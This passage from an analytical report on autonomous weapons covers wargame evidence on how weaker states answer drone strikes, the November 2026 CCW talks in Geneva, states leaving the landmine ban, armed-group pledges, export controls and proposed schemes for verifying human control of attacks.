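The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games is less reassuring for a commander in Katunia. The Americans did not strike when their drone was shot down because they did not much mind losing it, so the loss also gave them little reason to leave. To make them leave, Katunia would have to inflict a loss they cared about. Judging by the games, that means killing people, which brought strikes every time.

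*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) predicts that weaker states in this position will turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because they could no longer deter an invader by killing its soldiers. Like Paul Kahn's similar prediction, this one rests on reasoning rather than a test, and it doesn't match the record of armed groups' drone attacks well.

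The weaker side has alternatives to attacking civilians. It can attack drone crews and airbases, which are lawful targets. Losing them directly reduces the number of attacks the stronger side can make, as Ukraine hoped when it raided Russia's bomber bases. But they may be out of reach or too well defended. A nearby ally of the stronger side is often easier to hit, but attacking it may bring another enemy into the war. If the weaker side can hide, or shoot down enough machines to make the campaign pointless, it has no need to kill anyone far from the fighting.

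CNAS's *Game of Drones*, played in Washington over two days in October 2015, is one of the few games to give weaker actors their own teams. Two teams played major powers, one played a minor power and one played an armed group. Each pair of teams met in two scenarios, for 12 matchups in all. The players were experts from the American and allied militaries, universities, think tanks, the media and international organisations.

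The armed group mostly responded to enemy drones by changing its behaviour to avoid them. In one scenario, firing rockets under constant surveillance would have given away its position, so it attacked with explosive drones it had hidden in advance. In another, it was too weak to attack, so it put fake missiles on a drone, filmed the drone over an enemy base and published the video, which gave it time to rebuild. It also used small drones against civilian, government and military targets.

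The state teams shot down drones freely and expected little backlash. When they wanted to show resolve, they often preferred crewed aircraft, because using drones looked hesitant.

The armed group's attacks on civilians fit the prediction of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, but they are weak support for it. The group faced crewed forces as well as machines, and it might have attacked civilians in any case. The published findings mostly group the minor power with the major powers as "state actors", so it is hard to tell whether the minor power behaved differently.

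### A test with different players

Most of these players were Western experts deciding what a powerful state should do. Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating the games with players from other countries, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective. Other games also focused on powerful states. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) simulated small battles between American and Russian forces. An Atlantic Council game asked how underwater drones could help the United States defend Taiwan.

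War on the Rocks points out that the results of a war game depend on what its players know and how much risk they will accept. An American officer playing an insurgent may just reproduce what American officers believe about insurgents.

Language models are not yet a good substitute for human players. When Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the Taiwan game, describing the simulated players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But to check whether a model imitates a Yemeni commander well, researchers would first need games played by people who know how such commanders think.

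Researchers could run a better test with retired officers, former fighters, officials and mediators from countries that have been bombed by a stronger air force, all playing in their own languages. In every game, a stronger neighbour would attack a border post and kill 12 soldiers. One third of the teams would be told that crewed jets did it, another third that operators abroad flew remote-controlled drones, and the rest that autonomous drones chose the target. Each team would write its own response. Researchers who did not know which version the team had played would then record whether the team chose to attack the aircraft, their crews and bases, an ally, civilians or nobody.

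Comparing the piloted jets with the remote-controlled drones would show whether it matters that no pilot is at risk. Comparing the remote-controlled drones with the autonomous ones would show whether autonomy matters as well. The researchers could then give each plan to a separate team playing the stronger state and see whether that team escalates further.

The number of teams needed for each version is roughly

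$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of teams that choose a given response in the two versions being compared. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 30 percent of teams would attack an ally or civilians after a strike by jets and 60 percent after one by autonomous drones, *n* is about 40 teams per version, or 120 teams for all three. With four people per team, that is 480 people. If the shares were 30 and 45 percent, each version would need about 160 teams. A survey in the same countries would be a cheaper first step.

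Some players would hide their willingness to attack civilians, so the recorded share would probably be too low. A private vote before the discussion would reduce this problem and help show whether the group restrains its members or makes them more willing to attack. The researchers should also add a version in which the team sees only the wreckage and the dead, because people under attack often cannot tell whether an operator or a program chose them as targets.

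## The treaty proposed in Geneva and whom it would bind

Weaker states can also try to get autonomous weapons outlawed. About 100 states want a binding treaty, and many of them could neither build such weapons in large numbers nor easily defend themselves against them. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, they failed to start treaty negotiations and settled for two more years of talks.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

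Under the main proposal, states would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control, ban those that target people, and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has put this into treaty language in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which adds two clauses to the expert group's draft report of July 2026.

The draft already dealt with control. It would prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Other autonomous weapons would have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and armies would have to test them in realistic conditions. Much of this spells out what the law of war already implies by forbidding indiscriminate attacks.

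The ICRC's first addition goes further and would ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an antipersonnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon of this kind would not pose a serious risk to civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would get hold of these weapons.

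The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which is a military objective only because of how the army is using it and may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the July version left it out.

The two texts would treat differently the attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine says Russian drones chose their own targets. A petrol station is not military by nature, so the ICRC's rule would forbid the attack even if the Russians thought the station supplied the Ukrainian army. Under the July draft, the attack could be lawful if the station did supply the army and the attacker could limit the harm to civilians.

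The ICRC's additions would also help guerrillas more than armies. Autonomous weapons could not target fighters on foot or in civilian pick-ups, but they could still target the stronger side's tanks and warships. That gives a strong state a reason to reject the additions. The additions could also encourage soldiers to travel in civilian cars, as the Yugoslav army did in Kosovo.

### The November conference

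On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to urge the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Nine abstained, and Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

The vote overstates support for a treaty because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these states as supporting binding rules or being open to negotiating them. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also put the number at around 100. The campaign has elsewhere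 claimed 130 supporters. A majority was not enough, because the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, but the final mandate was weaker than either proposal.

| | Seven countries, early October | Schialer's draft, 23 October | Agreed on 21 November |
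|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | Negotiate | "Elaborate, by consensus" |
| Result | Draft protocol | Draft protocol | An instrument, binding or not |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |

(A protocol is a binding treaty attached to the CCW.)

Russia did much to weaken the result. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. The talks continued informally all week to get around its veto. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text. Negotiators finished at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026)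 reports that several pro-treaty countries had softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but also a glass half full or half empty. The mandate does make some progress, because the expert group now has to produce an instrument, whereas before it had worked only on "a set of elements" of one, in the words of the GGE on LAWS text. But any member can still block the result in 2028, and the CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003.

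The pro-treaty states could also negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008, and produced strong treaties that Russia and the United States never joined. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do the same if the CCW stays blocked. Such a treaty could include everything the ICRC wants, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.

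### What governments want

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument in a paper of 4 November. The United States argued that states could adopt voluntary rules sooner than a treaty and update them as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for members and non-members. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

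The point about updating is fair, since a treaty might take years to amend. But a government can drop a voluntary rule even faster than it can amend one. The argument about civilians seems to support regulation more than having no binding rules, because the ICRC's proposal would still allow weapons that target tanks and radars.

Russia argues that existing law is enough and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. On the day the conference opened, its foreign ministry called new limits premature, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and voluntary parts. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons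 would qualify. Under its definition, for example, a weapon must be impossible to stop once started.

Most governments reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Weaker states also have practical reasons to support a ban. A state that cannot shoot down large numbers of drones gains protection from a ban and gives up little. Pakistan, which has been hit by hundreds of American drone strikes and faces a much larger neighbour in India, submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument in 2024 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). States threatened by insurgents may also worry that the weapons will spread to armed groups.

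Other weaker states want autonomous weapons. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, faces heavy jamming and is testing drones that select their own targets, so a ban would take away weapons it may need. Belarus and North Korea are also much weaker than the countries they fear, and both voted against negotiations.

In a joint paper for the 2025 CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, a group of states including Finland, Pakistan, Nigeria and Sierra Leone said the expert group's draft was good enough to fulfil the group's mandate. According to Stop Killer Robots, the 46 countries behind the paper include some that have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons and some that could suffer most from them. Finland was also leaving the treaty banning landmines at about the same time.

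### Five states leave the landmine ban

The 1997 treaty bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving it, citing the increased military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus. Finland announced in April that it also intended to leave. The last of the five withdrawals took effect in February 2026.

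Russia had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and it used mines in Ukraine on a huge scale. Its minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, which showed its neighbours how much mines help a defender. Finland, which had joined the treaty only in 2012, had destroyed about a million mines and now had reason to want mines again.

The same argument applies to autonomous weapons. A small country next to a large one is short of soldiers, and a drone that needs no pilot would partly make up for that. If Russia fielded such drones in large numbers and kept refusing to join a treaty on them, its neighbours would be under at least as much pressure to leave it as with mines.

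The threat from Russia does not by itself explain who left the landmine treaty, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed. So did about 160 other states, most of which face no comparable threat. The treaty has also influenced countries outside it. The United States never joined but hardly used antipersonnel mines for more than 30 years, although in November 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine.

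The Mine Ban Treaty is designed to stop members from leaving when they most want to. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country that is at war by then stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine tested this rule in July 2025 by telling the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a similar rule with a one-year notice period, which would apply to a protocol on autonomous weapons. A government that expects a war therefore has to leave early, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did, or break the rules later.

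Software would make it easier to abandon a treaty quickly. Finland has to make or buy new mines, but an army with drones like the Bumblebee, which can work with or without a pilot, might only need to change a setting. This could help keep states in the treaty, because a threatened state gives up less by staying if it can catch up within weeks. It could also make the treaty fragile, because every member would know that its neighbour could abandon it just as quickly.

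The ICRC's version of the treaty may be easier for a threatened state to accept because the state could still use autonomous weapons against an invader's tanks. However, the landmine treaty also allowed anti-vehicle mines, and five states left it anyway.

A state can also stay in a treaty and evade it. It could have an operator approve a hundred targets with one click and call the weapon remote-controlled, or describe a drone that attacks people in cars as an anti-vehicle weapon. The ICRC's limit to targets that are military by nature would rule out using such a drone on civilian cars. Bulk approval is harder to prevent without a rule on how much time and information the operator must have.

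### How the law of war binds armed groups

Armed groups cannot join the CCW, but the law of war already binds them. Customary rules on matters such as human shields apply to them, and an article common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 covers each party to a civil war, including rebels. One common legal explanation is that a state accepts a treaty on behalf of everyone on its territory, but people trying to overthrow that state are unlikely to find this persuasive.

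A new treaty might not cover armed groups. The landmine ban places duties only on states, which must punish people who break it on their territory. A 2001 amendment to the CCW makes the convention binding on both sides of a civil war in any member state that accepts the amendment. But negotiators can narrow the scope of later protocols, so they would have to decide whether the rules on autonomous weapons apply to armed groups.

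The law also gives rebels little in return for obeying it. In a war between states, a captured soldier who has fought lawfully is a prisoner of war, and the enemy cannot prosecute him for fighting. But a government can try a captured rebel for taking up arms, however careful he was to avoid harming civilians. His best hope is an amnesty after the war, which is usually easier to get if he has not committed war crimes.

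### What pledges on landmines achieved

Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, lets armed groups commit to humanitarian rules themselves. About 50 groups have signed its pledge on landmines, promising never to use antipersonnel mines, to destroy their stocks and to let Geneva Call check that they comply. The pledge covers any explosive device that a person sets off by presence or contact, including homemade bombs with sensitive pressure plates.

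Some signatories clearly kept their word. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stored mines by 2019. In Sudan, the main southern rebel movement signed in 2001. This probably made it easier for the government to join the landmine treaty two years later, since the army no longer had to fear being the only side to give up mines.

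The pledges probably look more effective than they were, because groups that already had little use for mines were the most likely to sign. Some of the heaviest users never signed. The Islamic State left mines and booby traps across Mosul. The Houthis have laid mines on a vast scale, although Yemen is a party to the treaty.

The Taliban condemned mines as un-Islamic in 1998, then killed many civilians with pressure-plate bombs while fighting the American-led coalition. In 2012 they said they set off all their mines by remote control and only against military targets, but the UN mission in Afghanistan kept recording civilians killed by pressure plates. An armed group with autonomous drones could similarly claim that an operator had chosen every target, and this would be harder to disprove because a pressure plate is at least visible.

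A group seems most likely to comply if it wants to govern and needs recognition abroad or help from local people. When mines kill farmers, their neighbours start informing on the group that laid them, and drones that mistake a farmer's truck for an army vehicle would have the same effect. Most groups would also lose little by giving up autonomous drones today, since few of them need autonomy yet. A pledge may therefore be easier to get now than after a group has come to rely on the weapons.

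A group is more likely to refuse if its enemy uses autonomous weapons against it, if jamming has made its piloted drones useless, or if a friendly government offers it better ones for free. Some groups also want people to fear them. The Islamic State filmed its own atrocities, so the threat of a bad reputation would have had little effect on it.

### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls work best on equipment that is large, specialised and made by few companies. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 supplier countries, applies its strictest limits to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An FPV drone carries a few kilograms for a few tens of kilometres and may use an ordinary commercial computer, like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones.

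Determined buyers can also get around some controls. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods important to its arms industry were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full-scale invasion. Much of the trade had moved to other countries, such as China, though Russia often paid more.

A higher price may still discourage some buyers. On the earlier assumptions about a $500 drone, a $300 guidance computer is worth buying whether jammed pilots hit their targets 45 percent of the time or 30 percent. If controls double the computer's price to $600, it is worth buying only when pilots hit 30 percent of the time. Controls are therefore least effective where jamming is heaviest and armies most want autonomy.

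Armed groups have less money and fewer front companies than Russia, so controls may limit how many drones they can build. But controls would be unlikely to stop a group from building a prototype, and they don't affect software that a group has already copied.

Sanctions are meant to cut off money as well as parts. They can ruin a trader with accounts in Dubai or a shipping company that needs insurance, and such middlemen often matter more to a weapons programme than its commanders do. They have little effect on a fighter in the mountains, who has no foreign bank account to freeze. Russia has greatly increased its drone production despite some of the heaviest sanctions ever imposed, so sanctions on states seem more likely to slow an important weapons programme than to end it.

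Sanctions can also make it harder to persuade armed groups. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that fought Turkey, signed Geneva Call's landmine pledge in 2006. The United States lists the PKK as a terrorist organisation, and in 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that makes it a crime to train such groups, even in using international law to settle disputes peacefully. An American charity that taught a listed group the rules on autonomous weapons could therefore be prosecuted. Governments could exempt this work without easing the ban on money and arms.

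### Prosecution and pressure on suppliers

The International Criminal Court can try both officials and rebels, and nearly all the people it has convicted of war crimes belonged to armed groups or militias. Deliberately attacking civilians is already a crime there, whatever the weapon. The court's list of crimes does not include using an autonomous weapon, and a new treaty would not change that unless the court's members also amended the list.

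Proving intent would be the hardest part. A commander who sends a drone to kill civilians is as guilty as with any other weapon, but one who sends it to find tanks can say that nobody intended it to hit a bus. A treaty could help by requiring records of what the commander ordered and how the weapon had performed in tests. A commander who kept using a weapon after it had hit several buses would find it harder to claim that the next one was unexpected.

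A court also needs custody of the defendant to hold a trial. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but Russia does not hand over its citizens. Rebels are easier to arrest once they lose a war or travel abroad. Courts are therefore more likely to try members of a defeated armed group than officers of a powerful state, which gives armed groups another reason to see the law as biased.

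Pressure on the states that supply armed groups is probably the most useful tool for restraining those groups, because a government is the most likely source of a finished autonomous weapon. A treaty could forbid members to give the weapons to anyone who has not accepted its rules. Other states could then publicly name the supplier, sanction its arms companies and search ships.

Such pressure has a mixed record at best. A UN arms embargo has covered the Houthis since 2015, yet they still received Iranian missiles and drones. In July 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis said they had seized about 750 tons of Iranian weapons in one operation. Seizures like this cost the supplier money and provide evidence against it, but a shipment that large suggests that many more weapons may have got through. Libya had been under an embargo for years when Turkish Kargu-2 drones arrived there.

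Pressure should work better on a supplier with more to lose. Iran was already under heavy sanctions and at odds with most of the countries that might have punished it. Turkey sells drones to many governments and belongs to NATO, so its customers and allies could punish it for passing weapons that select their own targets to a militia, if they were willing to quarrel with it.

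## Checking whether a weapon is autonomous

The Bumblebee drone looks the same whether or not a pilot is flying it, a problem that anyone checking compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would face constantly. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a software switch might be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists who want a ban, yet they thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option.

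Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect than autonomous ones because inspectors can measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas a data centre holds no physical trace of which computations it has run, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. The same is true of the computer in a drone.

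### An inspector at a drone depot

Suppose an inspector visits a depot with 10,000 quadcopters. Each has a camera, a radio and a small computer. The army says the computer only steers the drone to an object that an operator has marked.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No radio or cable means no operator during the flight | A radio shows only that an operator could take part |
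| Code | What the software recognises, and whether it waits for an order | Which code the drone will carry tomorrow |
| Test records | Trials in which drones found and hit targets unaided | Trials that the army left out or ran in simulation |
| Flight logs | When the link worked and what the operator ordered | Whether someone edited the log, and what happened after the link failed |

Armies would probably refuse to show a weapon's code, even though it looks like the best evidence of whether the weapon is autonomous. The code can also be hard to read, especially if its makers have disguised it. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for interpreting neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

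Even if an inspector could read the code perfectly, the army could upload a different version soon afterwards (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). If 1 percent of an army's 10,000 drones carried forbidden software, checking 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the army loaded the forbidden software only after the inspector left, even checking all 10,000 would find nothing.

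Test records are more promising, though less so than in 2013, when Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials that would be hard to hide. Engineers can now do more testing in simulation, a trial of terminal guidance looks much like a trial of autonomy, and an army at war can test its weapons on the enemy, as Ukraine says Russia did at Zaporizhzhia.

The definition in the GGE on LAWS text covers weapons that "can" select and engage a target without an operator, so an inspector would have to prove that a drone lacks this ability. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) proposes checking instead that a person controlled each attack. The Geneva drafts have since moved partly in this direction. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes a September 2026 text that recognises the need for human control and oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

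### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. A state registers its remote-controlled weapons with an international treaty body. It fits a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public, to each control station and possibly to each weapon.
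2. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves with codes, perhaps stored on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
3. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the orders to select and attack the target.
4. The station's glass box stores a hash of this record and the time of the order. The state keeps the record itself.
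5. The control station sends the hash and the time to the glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fires.
6. Inspectors visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes.
7. If an attack looks suspicious, the treaty body asks for the record, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. The order must also have come before the shot.

Altmann's 2024 version adds a delay, probably of months, so that the records no longer help an enemy by the time the treaty body sees them. The treaty body could choose attacks to check at random or look for warning signs, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. At 32 bytes each, a common size, the hashes for a million attacks would fill only about 32 megabytes.

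The records would also expose bulk approval, because the video would show how long an officer spent on each target. Gubrud and Altmann require that a commander, when approving a target, be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Many armies that use targeting software would probably fail to meet this standard.

### Forgeries and lost links

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but the record may have been false from the start. An army could film an operator pressing a button while software chose the target. The fake would have to exist before the weapon fired and fit the time, place and damage of the real attack. Faking thousands of records by hand would be laborious, though AI-generated video makes it easier than it was in 2013. Using unregistered weapons and keeping no records would be simpler. Investigators would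 then have to establish whose weapon it was before they could ask for anything. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

Lost links are a bigger problem. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that people chose the targets in Ukraine's Spiderweb raid, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack even if jamming cut its link. The control station could still seal a record of the operator's decision, made before the link failed, but that record would not show whether the drone then hit the object the operator had marked.

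For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests that the weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. A jammer near the target would block that transmission. If jamming interrupts 300 of an army's 1,000 attacks in a day, 30 forbidden attacks with the same gap in their records would be hard to pick out. Having the station calculate both hashes also removes an independent check, since the army controls the station. These problems matter because the typical drone in Ukraine flies only once. Fibre-optic drones would be the easiest to check, as they normally keep their link until impact.

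*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes moving part of the checking onto the drone. An army would register the exact state of each system's AI model, and an onboard chip would apply legal rules before each manoeuvre and return its records when the drone reconnected. Registration could help with the software problem, because investigators could compare the code in a wreck with the registered version. But a drone that explodes can't reconnect to return its records, and the proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

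### Captured drones and closed doors

A captured drone provides evidence that its owner cannot withhold. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) proposes using drone forensics after an attack to check whether a state has broken the rules. The computer that Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia shows how much investigators can learn when the owner has not encrypted it.

The code shows what a drone could do, which may differ from what it did on its last flight. The captor also has a motive to plant or hide evidence, so an independent laboratory would need the wreck quickly. If the glass box survived, investigators could check whether a control station had issued an order just before the attack. If an armed group captured a registered drone and put its own software on it, investigators might blame the original owner.

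A state can defeat the scheme by refusing inspection, without forging anything. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has ever taken place.

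A treaty on autonomous weapons could treat a missing record as a violation. This would be unfair to an army whose control station had been bombed, unless it kept encrypted copies elsewhere. Even proof of a violation may not lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids confronting violators in order to protect the agreement.

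Altmann considers the extra cost of the scheme negligible compared with that of the weapons. This is probably true of a Reaper, but a glass box costing $50 (an invented figure) would add a tenth to the price of a $500 quadcopter. Fitting one to each of the nine million drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2026 would cost $450 million.

### Limits that are easier to see

Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best rule for an inspector, who could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

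States could instead limit the number, size, range or payload of their drones. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe capped tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons, and its members exchanged photographs and technical data. Altmann proposes a similar exchange for remote-controlled weapons, which would include data on their size. A cap on range or payload would also limit the harm a drone could do, whether a person or a program chose its target.

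Such limits suit large drones at known bases. They would be much harder to apply to quadcopters built in hundreds of workshops, because a bigger battery can extend a quadcopter's range and a delivery drone can carry explosives. Earlier treaties dealt with far fewer sites. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers inspections of military factories technically feasible but expects secrecy and a lack of political will to be large barriers. It also suggests monitoring the production of robots and their components, which would be difficult for small drones because many of their parts are also used in toys and cameras.

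A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Schwarz and Dorsey list among the main proposals, is a clear rule but not much easier to check. Within minutes, a user can replace software that recognises tanks with software that recognises people. Piloted drones also kill people, so the victims' injuries would not show whether a person or software had chosen them. If drones with no radio or cable repeatedly attacked people walking in open country, that would be much better evidence that software was choosing the targets.

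### What inspection gives away

Inspectors may also learn things they did not come to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack using what it learned.

The first condition can be written, in a slightly simplified form, as

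$$\big(\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)\big)\,S \ \ge\ \lambda G-k$$

The inspected state has a chance λ of secretly acquiring the weapon in one period, at a cost of *k*. Success would be worth *G* to it, compared with having no deal. If it fails, inspectors detect the attempt with probability τ. The deal ends if the state succeeds or gets caught, and *S* is the most it could lose as a result. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

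Suppose *S* is 6, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1 (invented units). Inspectors need to catch at least 37.5 percent of failed attempts if λ is 20 percent, and about 76 percent if λ is 30 percent. Autonomous weapons probably need much closer monitoring than battleships, because an army can change software overnight, while a battleship takes years to build.

The second condition sets an upper limit. If the most access the inspected state can safely allow gives a 60 percent chance of detection, a deal is possible only in the first case.

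Coe and Vaynman support the theory with government documents. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without requiring inspections, because spies could see the ships under construction. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. The documents are good evidence that governments thought about this trade-off, though not that it was always decisive.

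Technology can sometimes ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. During the INF treaty talks, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Sealed records similarly let an army prove what a weapon's operator did without handing over the weapon's code.

### Why drones are especially hard to limit

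In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies to see which ones states had managed to limit. They asked how easily an observer can tell the military version from a civilian one, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Giving inspectors access to a widely used technology is risky because it is usually found near other secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
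|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian goods | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreed limits | Warships and tanks: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell from civilian goods | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006 and cyber weapons: no agreed limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Of the five technologies in it, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, and that treaty lacks formal verification and has been notoriously violated by states. Five cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as governments wanting drones too much to limit them. But the reasoning fits the inspector's problem well, and inspectors face a second difficulty because they must also tell piloted drones from autonomous ones when both are military.

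Many recent proposals for verifying AI agreements concern data centres, which are larger and fewer than drones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that inspectors could visit data centres using existing methods, though visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make it the opposite of drones on both counts. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* considers some checks on data centres workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons.

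### When survival depends on hiding

The trade-off is harsher for a weaker party that survives by hiding. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to check that it had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its attempt to build nuclear ones. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access.

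Saddam had good reason to refuse. The United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman's account shows how a weaker party can comply with the main rule but be unable to safely prove that it has.

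A treaty on autonomous weapons could put a weaker army in a similar position. The stronger side's most valuable secret is probably its code, which would help an opponent design decoys, while the weaker side's is often the location of its crews. Sealed records protect the code fairly well, but registering weapons and visiting control stations could reveal where the crews are. An armed group in Yemen would learn little it could use from the same kind of visit to an airbase in the United States.

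A thief who stole the treaty body's database would find more than the gibberish Gubrud and Altmann describe, because each hash comes with a time. If the database also identified the control station, an enemy could see how busy each station was and perhaps match the station's attacks with known strikes. Altmann's option of downloading the hashes from a national server would avoid many of the visits. A weaker army could also bring its glass boxes to a neutral place for inspection, though this would make it harder to confirm that they had been properly installed.

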